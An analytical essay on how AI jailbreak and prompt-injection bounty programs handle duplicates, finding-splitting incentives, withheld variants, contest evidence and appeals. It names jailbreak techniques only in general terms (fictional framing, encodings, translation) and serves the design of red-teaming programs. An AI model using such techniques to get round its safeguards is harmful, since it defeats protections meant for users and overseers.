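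The bounty's condition about code or configuration changes doesn't currently apply to jailbreaks, because the same rules exclude them. OpenAI (2025) also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE identifiers, under which it credits people in published advisories if they ask. If OpenAI extended the condition to jailbreaks, it would have to decide what counts as a code or configuration change to a model.

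If OpenAI rewrote the model's standing instructions or lowered a classifier's blocking threshold, most people would call that a configuration change. Retraining is less clear because it changes the model's parameters, which are neither code nor settings in the usual sense. But the company has to change a setting somewhere to deploy the retrained model, so on a literal reading, every model update would count as a configuration change.

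It would be harder to show that a particular report led to the update. A company that trains on many reported jailbreaks at once would probably have updated the model even if one report had been missing. If each researcher had to prove that the update depended on their report, nobody would get credit, although the reports together may have made the model much safer.

A fairer rule would credit everyone whose report the company used to train or test the update, including people who sent duplicates that added a useful variant. The company could record these reports as it assembled its training and test data. It should name each person only once per update, however many variants they sent, so that nobody has a reason to submit fifty rewordings to get fifty acknowledgements.

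## When does it pay a researcher to split a finding?

Splitting means submitting one discovery as several reports in the hope of several rewards. Someone who finds a fictional framing that works on five forbidden subjects in three languages could file one report or fifteen. Separate reports are honest if the researcher has found two unrelated methods, or can't tell whether two prompts use the same one. Analysts can seldom tell what a researcher knew when filing, so a program can rarely prove splitting and has to make it unprofitable instead.

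### A model based on 0DIN's rates

Take a researcher whose jailbreak works widely enough for 0DIN to rate it Medium. At 0DIN's maximum rates, a single broad report earns $2,500. The researcher could instead file *k* narrow reports, each of which 0DIN would rate Low. The first earns $500. If each later variant has a chance *p* of being accepted as new, the narrow reports earn this much on average:

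500 × (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)

The two choices pay the same when this equals 2,500. Dividing both sides by 500 gives 1 + (*k* − 1)*p* = 5, so the break-even number of reports is:

*k* = 1 + 4/*p*

If 0DIN accepts every variant, five narrow reports pay as much as the broad one, and a sixth makes splitting profitable. If it accepts half the variants, the researcher needs nine narrow reports to break even.

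The result depends heavily on the price of the broad report. The table below also uses 0DIN's $5,000 maximum for High severity and $1,000, the most its June 2026 scope page listed for a jailbreak.

| Chance that a later variant counts as new | Break-even, broad report worth $1,000 | Worth $2,500 | Worth $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 25% | 5 | 17 | 37 |
| 10% | 11 | 41 | 91 |

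The model leaves out effort and assumes that rejected variants earn nothing and that every accepted report earns the maximum for its severity. It also assumes that 0DIN will certainly accept the broad report as Medium, that no one else reports the jailbreak, and that *p* is the same for every variant. Several of these assumptions are unrealistic, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

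If each report takes work worth *c* dollars, the break-even number rises to 1 + 2,000/(500*p* − *c*). With a cost of $50 per report and a 50% chance of acceptance, it rises from 9 to 11. With a 10% chance, each extra report earns only its $50 cost on average, so no number of reports is enough to break even.

An analyst who has accepted three versions of one fictional frame will probably be harder to convince about the fourth. If the second report has a 50% chance of acceptance, the third 25%, the fourth 12.5% and so on, the researcher's average income never exceeds $1,000, however many reports they file. In general, if each report's chance is *p* times the previous one's, the limit is $500/(1 − *p*), which exceeds $2,500 only if *p* is above 0.8.

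Uncertainty about severity, by contrast, favors splitting. If the broad report has a 60% chance of a Medium rating and a 40% chance of a Low one, it is worth $1,700 on average. Four narrow reports would then pay more in total if 0DIN accepted them all. 0DIN reduces this uncertainty by estimating the likely bounty from a short abstract, but this also lets a researcher see the estimate for the broad report before deciding whether to split it. 0DIN can at least compare any narrow reports that follow with the abstract.

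Variants rejected as duplicates might still earn money. 0DIN's sliding scale for Low duplicates refers to the second and third "submission", without requiring that they come from different people. On a literal reading, a researcher could collect $850 by sending three rewordings that 0DIN considered the same jailbreak. 0DIN presumably means submissions from three different researchers.

0DIN also limits how far a researcher can split a finding by subject, because each jailbreak must work on at least two of 0DIN's five test subjects. Without reusing a subject, a researcher can make at most two eligible reports, but it takes five to match a Medium reward.

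### How the rules change the choice

An instance-level rule raises *p* almost to 1 and puts no practical limit on *k*, so fifty rewordings would earn $25,000 at 0DIN's Low rate, ten times as much as the broad report. A technique-level rule lowers *p* almost to 0 for rewordings, but encodings and translations may still count as new if the program defines techniques narrowly.

A program can also pay more for a broad report. 0DIN does this through a severity score that rises with the number of subjects and models a jailbreak works on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar change in Anthropic's private testing of safety classifiers. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic scaled each bounty by the number they obtained. It later increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks, reduced them for attacks that obtained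 fewer answers, and set the maximum at $35,000. It also added a multiplier of 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail that an unprotected model would give.

Under these rules, a researcher who can get answers to all eight questions with one method has little reason to report eight separate successes. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much the program pays for each number of answers, so readers can't calculate exactly where splitting would break even.

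Yahoo's parent division, then called Oath, used a simpler rule for ordinary software. Yahoo's *Policy Update* (2018) let a researcher who found the same bug on another host (a separate server address) add it to the existing report before triage for an extra 10%. While Oath was working on the bug, it treated a separate report as a duplicate. A $1,000 bug on four hosts would earn $1,300 in one report, but only $1,000 if the researcher filed four separate reports. A jailbreak program could copy this by paying a fixed bonus for each language or subject added to an open report. The researcher could then report before finishing their tests.

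Wordfence, which runs a bounty program for WordPress plugins and other components, also makes a single payment when the same vulnerable code appears in several plugins, applying a multiplier to the base rate. A flaw that needs more than one CVE identifier may still earn only one reward, at the higher rate.

Microsoft instead limits each submission to its Copilot program to one award, paying only the highest for which it qualifies. Under its current table, a complete report of an information-disclosure flaw rated Important earns $6,000, and one of a cross-site scripting flaw with the same rating earns $4,000. A researcher who put both in one submission would get $6,000, but could get $10,000 by filing them separately. Microsoft might reject the second report, but the researcher would lose little by filing it.

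This rule favours reporting two flaws separately, but other parts of the table discourage splitting one flaw. Microsoft pays a tenth of the usual amount for an incomplete report, so two incomplete reports in the same example would earn only $1,000 together. It pays nothing for Low severity, so a researcher can't profit by splitting one valuable finding into many Low ones. The Copilot program excludes most jailbreaks, but a jailbreak program that adopted the single-award rule would give researchers a reason to report methods separately when they would otherwise explain them together.

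Under HackerOne's standards, payment should reflect "the value provided, not simply the number of reports submitted", and programs should pay in full for the first three reports of a systemic issue. If a jailbreak program used this rule with 0DIN's rates, three Low reports would earn $1,500, and splitting would pay only if the discretionary bonus for further reports exceeded $1,000. But if the program paid the same $500 for a broad jailbreak as for a narrow one, three reports would earn three times as much as one. HackerOne partly offsets this incentive to split with an optional bonus for a report that maps all or many of the affected places.

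### Keeping a variant back until after a fix

A researcher can also split a finding over time by reporting one version now and holding another until the developer has fixed the first. This can pay well under HackerOne's standards, because a bypass of a completed fix earns a new bounty. The standards forbid stockpiling such bypasses, but a program may still offer a full bounty to a researcher who waits and at most a bonus to one who reports the bypass right away.

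A researcher who withholds a variant to claim a second bounty takes two risks. The repair may also stop the variant, or another researcher may report it first. If *B* is the second bounty, *q* the chance that the variant survives the repair, and *s* the chance that nobody else reports it first, withholding the variant is worth *q* × *s* × *B* on average. With a $2,500 bounty, a 50% chance that the variant survives and an 80% chance that nobody else reports it first, that is $1,000. A researcher who cared only about money would withhold the variant unless the bonus for disclosing it immediately exceeded that amount.

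A broader repair makes withholding a variant less tempting. If the variant's chance of surviving the repair fell to 10%, it would be worth only $200. The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that a developer who trains a classifier on many imitations of a reported jailbreak may protect itself against withheld variants as well as future ones. Weak repairs encourage withholding, because researchers learn that a second bounty usually follows the first.

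Withholding is hard to prove because a researcher who thought of the variant after the repair would file the same report as one who had it all along. A private program can check its logs, which may show that the researcher successfully tested the variant weeks before reporting the first version. Cunningham and colleagues required participants to document how they developed their attacks, which could provide similar evidence. Neither record is conclusive, since a researcher can develop a jailbreak on another account or on a model running on their own computer.

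Refusing to pay the original researcher for later variants would discourage the person who is probably best placed to test the repair, and the researcher could easily evade the rule by having a friend submit them. A fixed bonus for disclosing variants early seems better, perhaps with a further payment if the researcher tests the repair before the program closes the report. The bonus has to be large enough to compete with a second bounty, and the program should announce it in advance, because researchers can't weigh a bonus that is entirely at the program's discretion.

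### What people do when repeats earn money

No published study appears to measure how often researchers split jailbreak findings, so the calculations above describe incentives, not observed behaviour. The nearest evidence from a bounty program comes from an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

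The organisers wanted evidence of systematic failure, but many participants sent single prompts that had worked once. During the first day, the organisers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a more general failure. According to McGregor and colleagues, this "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that people could mass-produce to collect many $50 bounties. By the end of the day, the organisers had stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks.

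At these rates, ten single prompts earned as much as one systematic finding. A participant who could split a systematic finding into eleven prompts that all counted as new would have earned more by doing so. McGregor and colleagues don't report that anyone did this. Participants may have sent single prompts because these were easier to find, or because they didn't yet understand what the organisers wanted. The event is good evidence that small payments for individual prompts attract many of them, but weaker evidence that participants split findings deliberately.

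One participant's experience also shows why a program might keep the small payments. A security engineer began by submitting single-prompt jailbreaks for the $50 tier, and was frustrated when the organisers closed it to jailbreaks. After several discussions with them, he produced more systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work", bringing his total earnings to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe that he wouldn't have persisted without the early payments. They recommend some recognition for single examples, with limits to prevent mass production.

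Red-teaming contests have faced the same problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with 464 participants and 8,648 successful attacks. These were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read, rather than ordinary jailbreaks. The organisers removed duplicates using a hash, a short code computed from a text. In practice, even a one-letter change produces a different hash, so this removed only exact copies for the same model and task.

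The researchers later used text embeddings to look for successful attacks that differed only slightly. The largest group contained 63 attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one participant. Each of the three groups with the next widest range of scenarios also came from a single participant. Dziemian and colleagues note that some people may have submitted many attempts using a single strategy, which biases the statistics. The researchers were unsure how to remove this repetition and left it in the data.

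This was probably sensible, because the contest asked participants to attack many scenarios and models. But it shows that one person can turn one template into dozens of successes that count separately under exact matching. A bounty program with an instance-level rule would have owed that person 63 rewards.

Other contests made repetition less useful. In a challenge with $171,800 in prizes, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, counted one success per participant for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. Further prompts for the same combination earned no extra points on the main leaderboards, though the same attack could score again on another model or behaviour. Gray Swan reported that the top five participants each had 924 unique successes and were ranked by speed. Their identical scores suggest that they had reached the maximum, so another variant would have earned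 them no more points.

Paraphrasing a jailbreak didn't raise a participant's score on the main leaderboards, but the leaderboards didn't measure how many methods a participant had discovered. Someone with one method that worked everywhere could score as highly as someone who invented a new method for each task. That suits a contest measuring how many safeguards people can defeat. A bounty program that paid separately for each combination of model and subject would make splitting a finding highly profitable. Gray Swan's prize money was fixed, so more successes could increase a participant's share but not the total payout.

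*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which each entry contained one prompt for each of ten challenges. Competitors could submit up to 500 times a day, but a variant had to take one of the ten places in an entry. The *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest to extract secrets from protected models. The contest's scoring favoured attackers who used few chats and were among the first to break a defence, so repeated attempts could lower a score.

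A contest for ordinary software came closest to using the fix test. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019), one group of teams wrote programs and another submitted test cases that exposed defects. If a single fix corrected several failing tests, the organisers treated them as "morally the same" and deducted points from the builders for only one. This gave the builders a reason to find the common cause, and once they had found it, the other teams gained nothing from having submitted many tests for the same defect. An AI developer has a similar financial reason to look for broad repairs, but unlike the builders, it also decides whether reports are duplicates.

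### The effect of AI-generated reports

Language models reduce the work of writing and submitting each report, which should make splitting a finding more attractive. They can also produce new wording for every variant. Recent changes to software bounties show how much the volume of reports has grown, but not how much of that growth comes from splitting.

GitHub reported a sharp increase in submissions that showed no real security impact. Some had no working demonstration, and others described problems that GitHub's rules already excluded. GitHub began giving branded merchandise instead of money for reports that led to a code or documentation fix but showed no significant security impact. It still welcomes research done with AI if a person has checked the result.

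In July 2026, GitHub (2026) went further and set fixed public rewards of $250 for Low, $2,000 for Medium, $5,000 for High and $10,000 for Critical findings. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), this cut payments by at least half at every level. Researchers with a strong record can join a private program that pays from $1,000 to more than $30,000. Researchers who haven't yet met a minimum quality score can make up to four initial submissions.

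Other programs have ended or paused. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) attributes the end of curl's bounty to AI-generated submissions that pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. It adds that HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because AI had increased submissions beyond what triage could handle. These cases mostly concern invalid or unconfirmed reports. Reports split from one jailbreak can be valid, so requiring a working demonstration wouldn't stop them.

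A submission limit would have more effect. At 0DIN's rates, a newcomer allowed only four reports couldn't submit the five needed to match a Medium reward. But the limit would also stop an honest newcomer from reporting five different jailbreaks, and established researchers could still split findings as before.

### The researchers' case for separate reports

A program that treats every related report as an attempt to collect extra money will miss useful findings, because two variants can expose different gaps even if one person created both. LlamaGuard-8B, for example, was much weaker against Base64 than against templates, so fixing one weakness might barely affect the other.

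Finding a variant that works can also take considerable effort. In the contest studied by Dziemian and colleagues, participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. These averages include beginners and cover prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but they show that writing a new version is much easier than writing one that works.

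The researchers reran selected successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on a weaker model, Qwen3 VL 235B, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. Someone who adapts a known attack to a much more resistant model may therefore have discovered something new, even if the two prompts look alike.

*Feedback on Duplicate Report Merging and Fair Bounty Consideration for High-Effort Findings*, addressed to Elastic, makes a similar case. It argues that the 55 or more merged reports covered different features and attack paths, some of which needed no login while others needed an account with few privileges. The merged report was more than five months old and had earned nothing. Elastic moved the discussion to its bounty platform, so its side of the dispute isn't public, but reports that require different access could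 plausibly need different repairs.

Combining everything in one report also carries a risk. If a program decides that the report's main method is already known, it may close the whole report and overlook a new encoding described near the end. Separate reports protect against that, so a researcher may file them even without expecting to be paid more than once.

A program can offer the same protection within one report. It could judge each variant separately, pay a bonus for those that extend the finding, and pay a full reward for any that still work after the repair, keeping the original submission date. The researcher would then not need to hide a variant or file it again, and the program would know from the start which prompts belong together.

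## How can a researcher check or contest a duplicate decision?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak usually can't check whether somebody has already reported it. 0DIN, for example, lists 92 findings publicly and withholds 832, up from 767, so a researcher can search only about 10% of its collection.

Even with a published finding to compare against, a researcher may not be able to check the decision, because most public entries describe the jailbreak in a single sentence. One 0DIN entry mentions encoded text inside a fictional task, which sounds a lot like report D in the earlier example. The researcher who submitted D couldn't tell from that sentence whether the two jailbreaks share a story, an encoding or only a general idea.

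Nor can outsiders search what a company's own staff already know, although Salesforce and Microsoft can both reject a report on that basis.

### Why programs keep jailbreaks secret

Trail of Bits' *5 reasons to strive for better disclosure processes* (2024) explains that publishing a flaw in open-source software can alert attackers before a fix is ready. The danger is more immediate with a jailbreak, because an attacker often only has to copy the text.

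An ordinary software vulnerability usually no longer needs to be kept secret once it is fixed. GitLab, for example, publishes its record of a vulnerability 30 days after it releases the patch. But a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, and one that no longer works on its original target may still work on other models. 0DIN also has a commercial reason to keep findings secret, because it sells customers access to them hundreds of days before they become public.

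Anthropic has stricter terms. Participants in its model safety program may not disclose any jailbreak outside the program without consent, "even resolved ones". They must also keep the test questions, the details of the classifiers and the names of other participants confidential. A participant who disputes a duplicate decision therefore can't show the prompt to an outside expert without that consent. OpenAI also requires a confidentiality agreement for its biology bounty, but its announcement doesn't give the terms.

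At 0DIN, a researcher must keep a submission confidential during the two weeks of validation, and until public disclosure if they and 0DIN sign a contract. A researcher whose report is rejected as a duplicate has no contract, so, if the rule is read literally, they could publish the jailbreak after two weeks. If the report really was a duplicate, publishing it would also expose the original. 0DIN therefore has a practical reason to explain its rejections well.

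### Asking before submitting

Researchers can send 0DIN an abstract and read its reply before deciding whether to submit the full details. The reply covers only scope and the likely bounty. 0DIN doesn't promise to say whether the jailbreak is new, so researchers can't rely on this review to check for duplicates in advance.

Suppose 0DIN estimates a bounty of $2,500, and there is a 40% chance that somebody reported the same jailbreak more than a week earlier. If a late duplicate earns nothing, the full report is worth only $1,500 on average. The researcher can't estimate that chance, and may spend days on a report that 0DIN could have recognised as a duplicate from its own records.

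0DIN would have good reasons not to answer the question at this stage. An abstract may be too vague to compare with earlier reports, and people could find out what is in the hidden collection by sending abstracts of techniques they had never made work. A researcher who learned of a recent duplicate would also know when it was profitable to recruit a friend. For Medium jailbreaks, 0DIN could mostly avoid this last problem by warning only about close matches more than seven days old, because the period for sharing the bounty would already be over. It could also limit the number of abstracts per person to make the collection harder to search.

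### What a rejected researcher may see

According to HackerOne, programs on its platform don't have to give the second researcher access to the original report and can share only its number. In that case, HackerOne won't give access either, citing security and privacy concerns in *Hacker Mediation*.

GitLab doesn't give the second researcher access to the original report by default, because the details will become public anyway. Its staff can make an exception after checking that the report contains nothing sensitive about the first reporter. Salesforce offers an explanation and, if possible, general details of the earlier finding.

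Cantina, a platform for bug bounties and security competitions, never shows the researcher the original report. Rao writes in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* that a researcher can ask for another review by providing new proof of a different root cause, a different attack path, or a technical explanation missing from the original report. Without new proof, a complaint might not change the decision.

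Contesting a duplicate decision is awkward because the researcher has to prove a difference from a report they can't read. In ordinary software, they can at least trace the faulty code and let Cantina's staff compare it with the original report. A jailbreak researcher can't identify a root cause, so they have to rely on the attack path.

If a program closes D as a duplicate of A because both use a fictional frame, D's author could appeal by showing that the encoded request still works without the frame. But an author who doesn't know that the program based its decision on the frame may test the wrong part of the prompt. The program would help most by disclosing which feature it thinks the two reports share.

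### How to appeal

HackerOne offers mediation to researchers whose Signal, its measure of the quality of their past reports, is above zero. When a researcher requests mediation, the program gets an email asking it to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the report and decides whether to pursue the dispute with the program. In HackerOne's sample request, a researcher contests a duplicate decision on the grounds that the second report has a different target and a broader impact.

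HackerOne's mediators have backgrounds in security analysis, according to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*. If they agree with the researcher, they can ask the triage team to reconsider, have the report changed where appropriate, or make recommendations to the program. HackerOne may also choose to pay a correction from its own Make It Right Fund. Anthropic runs its model safety program through HackerOne, so participants may be able to use mediation, though Anthropic doesn't mention it in the program's rules. 0DIN's terms give an email address for questions and concerns but no appeal procedure.

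HackerOne won't mediate once a report has been closed for more than three months. That deadline could be too early for jailbreaks, because the best evidence that two reports are different may be that fixing one leaves the other working. If a program closes C as a duplicate of A and retrains the model to fix A four months later, C's author may find that the translation still works, but it will be too late to request mediation.

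The author could instead resubmit C as a way around the repair. HackerOne's standards count this as a new report if the program has marked the original "Resolved". A program that treats jailbreaks as a continuing problem may never mark it that way, which would leave the author with neither option. A jailbreak program could fix this by starting the three months on the date it tells researchers about a relevant repair.

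Researchers can ask Bugcrowd to reconsider a decision up to twice per submission. It is unclear whether this covers duplicates. When Bugcrowd launched the feature, it listed "Duplicate State" among the subjects of a request, but Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* doesn't list duplicates among the eligible submission types. Bugcrowd may record duplicate status separately, which would make the two documents compatible.

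If a new report makes GitLab realise that it wrongly dismissed an earlier one, GitLab reopens the earlier report and also pays the new reporter. It pays $100 for Low severity and its normal triage payment for higher levels. If a duplicate shows a greater impact than the original, GitLab pays the duplicate's reporter the difference between the two awards. A researcher who accepts that their jailbreak is a duplicate could ask for partial payment on the same grounds, for example because their version works on many more forbidden subjects.

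A researcher could also appeal on the grounds that the original report is old. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* suggests that programs stop rejecting duplicates once a Critical flaw has gone unresolved for 90 days, a High one for 180 days, or any other flaw for a year. They could then pay a full or partial bounty. This would help researchers who report known but unfixed jailbreaks, but a program with many of them could receive a large number of claims on the day each period ended. Paying a partial bounty to one reporter per period would be more manageable.

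### Does a researcher's reputation affect the outcome?

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology tested whether reviewers favour people with better reputations. They searched the study's 9,942 public HackerOne reports for pairs with similar text in the same category of flaw, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. Removing pairs with the same outcome and pairs involving duplicates left 259 pairs.

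They then ranked the outcomes from highest to lowest as resolved, informative, not applicable and spam, and compared the ranking with the reporters' reputation scores.

| Who got the better outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter with the higher reputation | 155 | 59.85% |
| The reporter with the lower reputation | 66 | 25.48% |
| Neither had the higher reputation | 38 | 14.67% |

Excluding ties, the reporter with the higher reputation did better in 70% of pairs. The correlation is clear, but it is weaker evidence of bias because the outcome itself affects the score. HackerOne raises a reporter's reputation for a resolved report and lowers it for spam. The researchers took the scores from public profiles, apparently as they stood when the data was gathered, after the decisions.

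Many pairs may also have had different reviewers with different policies. In one pair, both reports described clickjacking, in which a hidden page tricks a visitor into clicking on something. Palo Alto Software fixed the flaw reported by someone with a reputation of 8,342. Kubernetes, a software project, received a nearly identical demonstration from someone with a reputation of 44 and took no action because the attack changed nothing sensitive. The two organisations could reasonably have reached different conclusions regardless of who sent the reports.

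The researchers also trained a language model to predict whether a report was valid. Human reviewers had accepted 59% of the reports it rejected when the reporter was in the higher-reputation half, and 31% when the reporter was in the lower half. Reviewers may have been more lenient towards people they trusted, but experienced reporters may also have submitted more valid reports, with evidence such as videos that the model couldn't read.

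The study covers whether reports were valid, not whether they were duplicates, and doesn't examine jailbreaks separately, so it can't show that reputation affects decisions about variants. Still, deciding whether two prompts use the same technique takes judgment, which a reviewer's impression of the researcher could easily influence. A program can reduce this risk with little effort by hiding both researchers' names while an analyst compares the reports. The Signal rule also deserves scrutiny because it denies mediation to researchers with poor records even when the program has made a mistake.

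### What would make a decision easier to check?

HackerOne's framework recommends that a program tell the second researcher when the original report arrived, what it covered in general terms, and how the two reports overlap. The program can leave out sensitive details. The recommendations are voluntary and were written for ordinary vulnerabilities, but they adapt easily to jailbreaks. For example, a program could tell the researcher who submitted C that an earlier report, received on March 3, used the same fictional frame, and that translating the prompt made no difference in its tests.

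If the decision is right, this reveals almost nothing, because C's author already knows the technique. If it is wrong, the author learns the general name of another technique, which is much safer than receiving a second working jailbreak. The author can also see which feature to test in an appeal.

The label given for a duplicate has to be narrow enough for the researcher to identify the earlier jailbreak. For example, 0DIN has separate public entries for jailbreaks that present a request as a patent document, a crime report or a field manual. If 0DIN rejected a fourth jailbreak as a duplicate for using "documentation framing", the researcher couldn't tell which of the three it supposedly matched, or whether it matched any of them.

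0DIN's seven-day window for sharing a Medium bounty starts with the first report, so a researcher who doesn't know when that report arrived can't check whether they were wrongly denied up to $1,250.

A program could also make the date verifiable without revealing the report. When a report arrives, the program could combine its text with a long random number, compute a cryptographic hash of the two, and publish the hash immediately. In a later dispute, it would give the report and the random number to a reviewer, who could recompute the hash and confirm that the report existed by that date. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the text against the hash. This is a proposal, not a HackerOne recommendation, and it would prove only the date and the exact wording, not whether two different prompts were the same jailbreak.

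Claims that staff already knew about a problem need similar evidence. HackerOne's framework recommends a dated internal reference, a summary approved for outsiders or a redacted screenshot. Anderson advises Intigriti's customers to give the triage team a list of known vulnerabilities in advance. A developer could use such a list to show that it was working on a jailbreak pattern before a researcher reported a variant. The entry would have to be specific, because one that just said "role-play" would cover almost anything a researcher might submit.

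For a disputed $50,000 prize, an independent reviewer seems worth the cost. HackerOne's mediators come closest to this role, but the programs are HackerOne's customers. A developer and a researcher could instead agree on an outside specialist who signs the same confidentiality agreement, reads both reports with the names removed, and tests whether each jailbreak still works without the feature the two supposedly share. In a biology bounty, the specialist would also need clearance to see dangerous answers, which would leave few candidates. A $500 report would not justify the expense, so the researcher would have to settle for a specific explanation and one free reconsideration.

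A jailbreak program could also publish how many reports it closed as duplicates, how many of those decisions researchers contested, and how many it reversed, all without describing any prompts. On its coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard, Anthropic similarly counts the software bugs that its reports have led maintainers to acknowledge and patch, including bugs whose details aren't public. A low number of reversals would be reassuring only if researchers had enough information to appeal.
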